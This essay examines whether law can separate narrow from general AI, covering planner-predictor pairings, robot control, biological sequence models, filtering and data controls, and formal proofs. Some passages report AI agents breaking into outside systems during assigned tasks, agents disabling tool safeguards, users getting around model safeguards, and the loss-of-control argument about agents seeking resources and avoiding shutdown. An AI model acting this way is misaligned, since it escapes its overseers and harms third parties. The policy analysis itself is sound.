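In July 2026 Anthropic reported that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to handle movement. A regulator who tested only the language model would have missed this ability.

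Before general-purpose chatbots existed, Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that general intelligence might arrive as a combination of narrow systems. He described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as translating a document, along with systems that send each job to the right one. Many people who worried about superintelligence had instead imagined a single agent with its own goals.

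Similarly, no single employee of a chemical company needs to understand chemistry, finance, engineering and customer relations, because managers divide the work. Drexler also pointed to a translation system in which one component passed each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks. The networks came to specialise in different aspects of language during training, although nobody had assigned them specialities.

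The collection would also include services that develop new ones when a customer wants something no existing service can do. Drexler concluded that a sufficiently broad collection "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence".

He considered this safer than building a single general agent, because people could inspect the connections between the parts and no part would need open-ended goals. But he accepted that such services could help bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build. His argument is a problem for campaigners who offer specialised AI as the alternative to general AI, because it implies that connecting enough specialised systems properly produces general AI.

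Drexler's forecast has held up less well. He found it hard to imagine a single system that could generalise across all human knowledge, and large language models now come much closer to that than he expected. Developers usually give one general model control of specialised tools.

### A planner and a predictor

Suppose a paint manufacturer wants a solvent less harmful to its workers. It has a specialised chemistry model, the predictor, which only estimates how toxic a molecule is. It also has a general-purpose model, the planner, which suggests molecules, sends them to the predictor and uses the results to decide what to try next. After thousands of rounds, the planner produces a shortlist for the company's chemists.

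In the terms of Aguirre's essay, the predictor is very good at its task but has no autonomy or generality, and the planner supplies both. If a user replaced the goal with a harmful one, the software would stay the same. This table shows what each kind of rule would cover.

| Rule | Predictor alone | Planner alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of named models | Covered if listed | Covered if listed | Covered if either model is listed |
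| Ban on a dangerous ability | Covered only if its estimates are enough to provide that ability | Covered if it has the ability without the predictor | Covered if the pair has the ability, even if neither model does |
| Ban on hostile purposes | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the user's goal is hostile |

A list of individual models would work badly because the danger may come from pairing two of them. If there were 100 planners and 1,000 predictors, officials would have to consider 100,000 pairs, plus any combinations that included a third tool. They could list every planner instead, but that would amount to regulating general-purpose models.

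The capability rule fits the facts best if someone tests the planner and predictor together. The planner's developer may never have heard of the predictor, and the predictor's developer can't test it with every planner. The manufacturer knows about both but may have no experience of testing AI for dangerous abilities. It could also change the result by replacing either model with a newer version. The precautions against "transferable gains" in clause 13 of ControlAI's draft could cover some of this, since a system that is good at avoiding toxic molecules has learned something about finding them.

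Under the purpose rule, the evidence is in the user's instructions. If different companies host the models, only the planner's host sees the goal. The predictor's host sees a long series of molecules, which might look the same whether the user wants to avoid toxicity or increase it. If the user runs both models on a private computer, neither developer sees anything.

The planner is a better place for safeguards than the predictors, at least while a company hosts it, because it receives the goal and can direct thousands of predictors. This supports the campaigners' focus on general models. Some predictors could still be dangerous without a general model, since a human expert can do the planning instead.

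### Abilities outside the expected field

A regulator also needs to know the limits of a general model's abilities, and in robotics those limits have recently changed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with demonstrations of computer tasks such as formatting legal documents and making 3D models. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, recounts that Astra's skill with 3D models made people wonder whether it could control robots. The following week, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, which it did remarkably well by the fifth attempt.

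Testing has since become more systematic. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms and lighting. Results on other robot benchmarks have improved quickly. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, which sells evaluations of robot models, covers five benchmarks the company has tracked since January 2025. In August 2026 the best system could do a quarter of the tasks reliably, meaning in at least four attempts out of five. By November the figure was 43%. Playground credits two general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, with speeding up progress.

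General models can also learn what to do in unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on unfamiliar games that come without instructions. On 96% of the levels, the model needed fewer actions than the median person tested. Testing such a model only on the tasks it was trained for would miss much of what it can do.

None of these examples involves a narrow system that became general. A protein-structure predictor won't start controlling a robot, because it cannot take in a picture of a room or an instruction to tidy it. The risk to a legal classification comes from specialised products with a general model inside, and robotics may soon have many more of them.

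The evidence on whether general models are already better than specialised ones at controlling robots is mixed. Playground ranks general language models first and second, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. In October, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported on a simulated contest in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. Four leading general models beat specialised ones at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised model at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. These rankings are hard to compare because, as Anthropic found, a model's success depends heavily on how it is connected to the robot.

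If general models outperform specialised ones, robot makers will want to use them. A warehouse robot that only moves boxes might then contain a model that can also write software and give legal advice. An exemption limited to specialised models would apply to a shrinking share of the products people think of as specialised.

### What would show that a system is narrow

The most useful evidence would be a specialised model that matched the best general model in its field and was demonstrably poor at everything else. Michaud and colleagues have shown part of this in toy networks. Someone would need to repeat the result with a model that customers would pay for, and test that model on tasks far outside its field.

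Testers would also need to show that the missing skills were absent and not just hidden. They could compare the effort needed to restore a skill with the effort needed to teach it to a similar model that never had it. If restoring it took much less effort, some of the skill must have remained. Several researchers cited by O'Brien and colleagues regard resistance to many kinds of retraining as strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. But a failed attempt shows only that one method didn't work, so testers would have to record on a certificate what they tried and how much effort they put in.

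The filtering results would have to hold for much larger models. The largest model in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, while the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, had 405 billion. A test at that scale would involve training two frontier models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and letting outsiders try to restore the missing subject to the filtered one. Only a leading company or a government could easily afford this.

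The hardest requirement is that the system stay narrow when someone connects it to search engines, other models and tools. The filtered models already fail a simple version of this test, because they can use the missing information when a passage supplies it. A regulator might do better to certify a whole installation, such as a scan reader on a hospital computer that accepts only images and has no internet connection. Drexler likewise argues that developers can constrain a system by restricting the information and resources it receives. An inspector could check those restrictions in the hospital, but they would not apply to a copy of the model run elsewhere.

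## Whether benefit and danger fall on opposite sides of the line

A specialised system can be dangerous without ever becoming general. Campaigners for a ban usually mention specialised AI in connection with medicine and science, and general AI in connection with catastrophe. If benefit and danger really divided this way, a law that separated narrow from general AI would also separate good AI from bad. But there are examples of all four combinations:

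| | Beneficial | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Protein-structure prediction; weather forecasting | Models that could help someone design a toxin or alter a virus |
| General | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis; security proofs for 123 software libraries | Agents that break into other organisations' computers; chatbots that could advise a weapon maker |

Campaigners could accept every entry and still want the ban. Their main fear is that a general system could take control from everybody even if nobody wanted it to, whereas a narrow biological model would cause disaster only if a person misused it. They may be right that losing control would be the worse disaster. But a law that left narrow AI alone would need a second law to deal with dangerous narrow systems.

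### Protein structures and weather forecasts

Determining a single protein's structure by experiment can take months or years. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* counted about 213,000 structures in the main public archive of experimental results and 214 million in the database of AlphaFold's predictions. Predictions are less valuable than measurements, and scientists still check the ones that matter to them. But AlphaFold, a narrow system that can't write text, has provided a large benefit by making about a thousand times as many structures available.

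Weather forecasting has changed almost as quickly. A conventional forecast solves the equations of physics on a supercomputer, while an AI weather model learns from decades of past weather. In December 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its GenCast model had beaten the leading conventional forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97% of 1,320 measures. The centre has run its own AI model alongside the conventional one since February 2025 and has reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures.

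These results are good evidence for the campaigners, because neither AlphaFold nor GenCast needed a frontier model. Some specialised tools are built on a general model. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, describes a 2025 model that produced a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave, which may lead to a treatment. Google built that model on Gemma, its family of small, general-purpose language models. Gemma is far from the frontier, so a ban on only the most powerful models would not have affected this work.

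### Models trained on genes and proteins

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each of its building blocks. Developers can therefore train a model on proteins much as they would on text, by hiding some of the letters and having the model fill them in. The same idea applies to DNA, which has only four letters. A model that becomes good at this can predict whether a mutation will damage a protein, or write sequences that don't occur in nature.

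ESM3, a protein model from the American start-up EvolutionaryScale, designed a working fluorescent protein that was only 58% identical to the closest known one (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). The Arc Institute, a Californian non-profit, trained its Evo 2 model on about nine trillion letters of DNA from every domain of life.

Evo 2 can do many things with DNA, so someone could call it general within biology. But it can't plan a project or hold a conversation. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues describe tools of this kind as "narrow but highly capable" and warn that they could help with several steps towards a biological weapon. A model that predicts how a virus might escape people's immunity might help an attacker for the same reason it helps a vaccine designer.

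Researchers at a small American drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, reported a chemical version of this problem in 2022. They normally used their model to look for medicines. For a conference on weapons control, they had it look for toxic compounds instead, and within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidates, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers didn't make any of the compounds, and producing a weapon would take much more than a list of molecules.

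The company's model was equally narrow before and after the experiment, so a certificate of narrowness would have been accurate throughout but useless. A rule based on purpose would fit the case better, since the purpose had changed. But an inspector who looked at the software on an ordinary working day would have found it being used to look for drugs.

### How dangerous biological models are now

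The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) assessed three kinds of misuse separately. It found that existing tools could design toxins, though the harm would probably be local because toxins don't spread from person to person. Tools might predict some features related to how harmful a known pathogen is, but lacked the data to do this well. No tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no data that could train one to.

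The last of these findings needed qualifying within months. Researchers used Evo models to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, the viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of the genomes worked in the laboratory. They had started from a known bacteriophage, and according to Chan and colleagues, later work found that Evo 2's successes stay close to known sequences. Chan and colleagues also write that nobody has published a case of AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. A pandemic pathogen would have to copy itself in people, spread between them and get past their immunity, which is much harder than infecting a bacterium.

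A survey by RAND, an American research institute, and Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience is more worrying. They assessed 57 of the most advanced biological tools and rated 13 "Red", meaning of high concern, and 15 "Amber", according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Anyone could download eight of the Red tools in full. They found no relationship between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely its developers shared it, so developers were not, on the whole, more careful with the more dangerous tools.

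RAND also rated 29 leading tools neither Red nor Amber, so a ban on biological AI would overreach badly. In August 2026, RAND proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological weapons. Its report treats the risk as "potentially catastrophic yet manageable", in the words of Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

### What developers leave out

Some developers have tried to make their models safer by withholding training data. EvolutionaryScale removed viral proteins from the training data of the published version of ESM3. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its own model's training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models became noticeably worse at tasks involving the missing viruses. This also makes them less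 useful to someone developing a vaccine against those viruses.

Fine-tuning can weaken this protection. When some of the same researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect people, it regained a modest ability to make predictions about them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (October 2026) similarly found that filtering for protein models was "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The language models that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained on filtered text withstood 10,000 steps of retraining, but the institute notes that biological models are smaller and so easier to modify.

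A filtered model is therefore hard to classify under a capability-based law, because it lacks the dangerous ability when its developer publishes it but may have it a week later on someone else's computer.

### The 2023 threshold for biological models

The 2023 US executive order on AI was an early attempt to regulate biological models. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they had used "primarily biological sequence data". The lower threshold was sensible because biological models take far less compute than language models, so the general threshold would have missed all of them.

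| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Mostly biological data? | Position under the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica-120B (2022) | More than 10^23 | No | Probably not covered |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | About 6 × 10^23 | Yes | Above the threshold, but Chinese |
| ESM3, largest version (2024) | About 10^24 | Yes | Above the threshold |
| Evo 2 (2025) | 2.25 × 10^24 | Yes | Above the threshold, but released after the order ended |

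xTrimoPGLM, a protein model with 100 billion parameters, was trained on a trillion tokens, so the usual formula puts its training compute at 6 × 100 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10^23 operations. The figure for Evo 2 comes from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, which called Evo 2 the largest biological model then in existence. Evo 2's training compute was more than 20 times the biological threshold but only about a fortieth of the general one.

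The word "primarily" created a loophole. Meta trained Galactica mostly on scientific text, with some protein and DNA sequences mixed in, so it probably didn't count as a biological model. Epoch AI pointed out that a much larger language model, trained with 10^25 operations, could include every known protein sequence and still consist mostly of text. Such a model might be better at biology than a small specialised one, yet its developer would not have had to report it under either threshold.

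The amount of compute used to train a model also doesn't show which organisms it learned from. Evo 2 was far above the line even though its developers had excluded human viruses from its training data. A small model trained only on dangerous viruses could have been below it.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before the Arc Institute released Evo 2, and nothing has replaced the biological threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated on 16 November, finds no federal law that gives regulators broad powers over AI. The July 2026 research policy does not regulate purely computational work, and the November DNA-screening policy imposes duties on suppliers and their customers, who are not necessarily the people who build the models.

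European law has a similar gap. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must assess and reduce biological risks, but developers of specialised virus models have no such duty. The Act reserves its strictest model rules for general systems, roughly as campaigners recommend, so those rules don't cover some of the models that most worry biosecurity experts.

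Two American proposals would partly fill the gap. The Johns Hopkins guide suggests that the federal government evaluate a very small number of biological models as it does frontier systems. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report from August 2026, would regulate AI models and automated laboratories that exceed set levels of both compute and biological capability, alone or in combination. Adding a capability test to the compute threshold would exempt large but harmless models, but if a model had to exceed both levels, small and dangerous ones would still go unregulated.

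### Controlling the data instead

Training data may be easier to control than models, since a model can't learn much about viruses without data on viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting biological data into five levels. The lowest level would cover the vast majority of the data and carry no restrictions. The highest would cover data on altered viruses that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than natural ones. Scientists who wanted to use the most sensitive data would bring their software to a secure computer and leave with only their results, as many medical researchers already do with patients' records.

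Bloomfield and colleagues define each level by capability, as data "reasonably anticipated" to enable an AI system to learn certain things, and then list examples of data that might qualify. The American framework of 2017 left the same two words undefined, which caused years of argument. Bloomfield and colleagues seem aware of the problem, because they want officials to turn the levels into objective classifications that researchers can readily apply.

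That will take experiments nobody has done yet. The levels are based on the assumption that a model learns most about how dangerous a virus is from laboratory measurements of what the virus does. But some models can already predict from a virus's sequence alone how well it will thrive, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if this became common.

The controls would cover only new data. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, thinks withdrawing data that is already public would be futile, and argues that most of the data for future models doesn't exist yet. She says it is still unclear whether controls on human pathogen data would be enough. If the controls had to cover much more of biology, they would start to obstruct the medical research that campaigners want to protect.

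Another option is to restrict access to the finished tools. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would match the checks on users to the risk of each tool. A tool's host could ask who wanted it and why, so the decision would again take purpose into account. This would not restrict the eight "Red" tools that people can already download.

None of these proposals depends on whether a model is narrow or general. A rule on virus data would apply equally to the developer of a specialised protein model and to a chatbot developer who wanted to add virology to the chatbot's training.

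### The danger from general systems

According to the argument from loss of control, an AI agent could do almost any task better if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. An agent told to get the highest possible score on a test, for example, could do better with more computing power and access to the answers. A protein-structure predictor can't pursue these advantages, because it models only molecules. An agent that understands computers, money and people might be able to. If it were also more skilled with all three than the people supervising it, they might be unable to stop it, even though nobody had meant any harm.

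In the test escapes of 2026, several companies' agents broke into outside systems while working on assigned tasks. These incidents fit the early part of this argument but are weak evidence for the end of it, because guessing a password takes far less capability than defeating a government. They do show that an agent can cause harm without a malicious user, which no protein model has done.

General models could also help someone who does mean harm, but the evidence for this is mixed. Early studies found little effect. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave them at most a slight advantage over the internet alone, too small to be statistically significant. In a later trial with 153 people, access to models from mid-2025 didn't significantly improve beginners' ability to complete biological laboratory tasks. But a 2026 study found that on biosecurity-related tasks done entirely on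 a computer, beginners with a language model were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

Chan and colleagues, who review these studies, warn against comparing the results directly because the studies measured different things. The pattern still makes sense, since a chatbot can explain a procedure but can't give someone steady hands or years of practice. It is less reassuring now because the laboratory trial used models that are well over a year old.

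In December 2026 the biosecurity group SecureBio published its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, an assessment of OpenAI's newest model. SecureBio found the model highly capable in biology but not a "distinct step change" from earlier ones. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading DNA screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every time. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

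OpenAI could fix the fault because it still controlled the model. Developers no longer control the many biological models they have already published, so a narrow model can be harder to make safe than a far more powerful general one.

A company that controls its model may still be unable to tell what its customers intend. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September, in which scientists used its Claude models for research that could have supported biological weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the scientists had got around the company's safeguards, but Anthropic called them "working scientists" and did not assert that they intended harm. Anthropic couldn't establish their purpose even though it had their conversations, which most regulators would not have.

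General models can also make narrow ones easier to misuse, as with the planner and the toxicity predictor. Many biological tools need an expert who can choose the right one, prepare the data and interpret the output. The Frontier Model Forum cites tests in which AI agents could already do some of this work, and warns that safeguards built into a biological tool probably won't be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them.

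### What general systems have achieved

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, a general-purpose model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians had proved many other theorems by assuming the hypothesis was true, and those results no longer depend on that assumption.

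A month earlier, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) had described work of more immediate use. Working with a company called Theorem, Anthropic had Claude write machine-checked proofs about the security of 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs first. Such a proof can establish, for example, that a program will never crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size, which is a much stronger guarantee than a test on a few thousand examples.

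Work like this used to be extremely slow. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. Many of the new proofs would have taken less work, because they cover smaller programs and more limited properties. But few volunteers who maintain a free software library could have paid for even one such proof.

### What a ban would have cost

If Congress had enacted the Sanders-Casar proposal at the start of 2026, its pause on advanced development would probably have stopped companies from training the models that did this work. The British draft might have allowed a model that only proved theorems, but developers who trained a model to find security bugs would have faced the same legal risk as the company that tests its clients' networks.

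Campaigners can reply that specialised systems would have reached many of the same results later, and more safely. This reply works well for mathematics. A system that only writes proofs in Lean needs no internet connection or knowledge of people, and nobody has to trust it, because a simple program checks its proofs.

The closest comparison comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language for them, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, scored 35. It read the problems in English and finished within the contest's four and a half hours.

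This suggests that specialised systems weren't far behind general ones at mathematics. It doesn't prove that general systems are better, because the problems were different and the general model had benefited from another year of progress. However, Google DeepMind had used a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems into formal language for AlphaProof's training. A ban strict enough to cover that version of Gemini would have removed one of the specialised system's main sources of practice problems.

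The comparison differs in other fields. General models have recently overtaken specialised ones on some robot tasks but still do worse on others. In biology, Chan and colleagues report that Claude, working on its own, has designed proteins that bind to a chosen target, and that laboratory tests confirmed the results. Specialised models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo already did this well, so a ban on general models would have sacrificed less benefit here. In weather forecasting and protein structure prediction, the loss would probably have been very small.

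How much is lost by waiting also depends on the subject. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, and a proof in 2036 would have been worth nearly as much as one in 2026. But a hospital can't wait ten years for someone to find a security hole in its software, and a patient who needs a new drug can't wait that long for it to be developed. Campaigners who promise that specialised AI will deliver the same benefits later would need to say how much later, and so far they have given no estimate.
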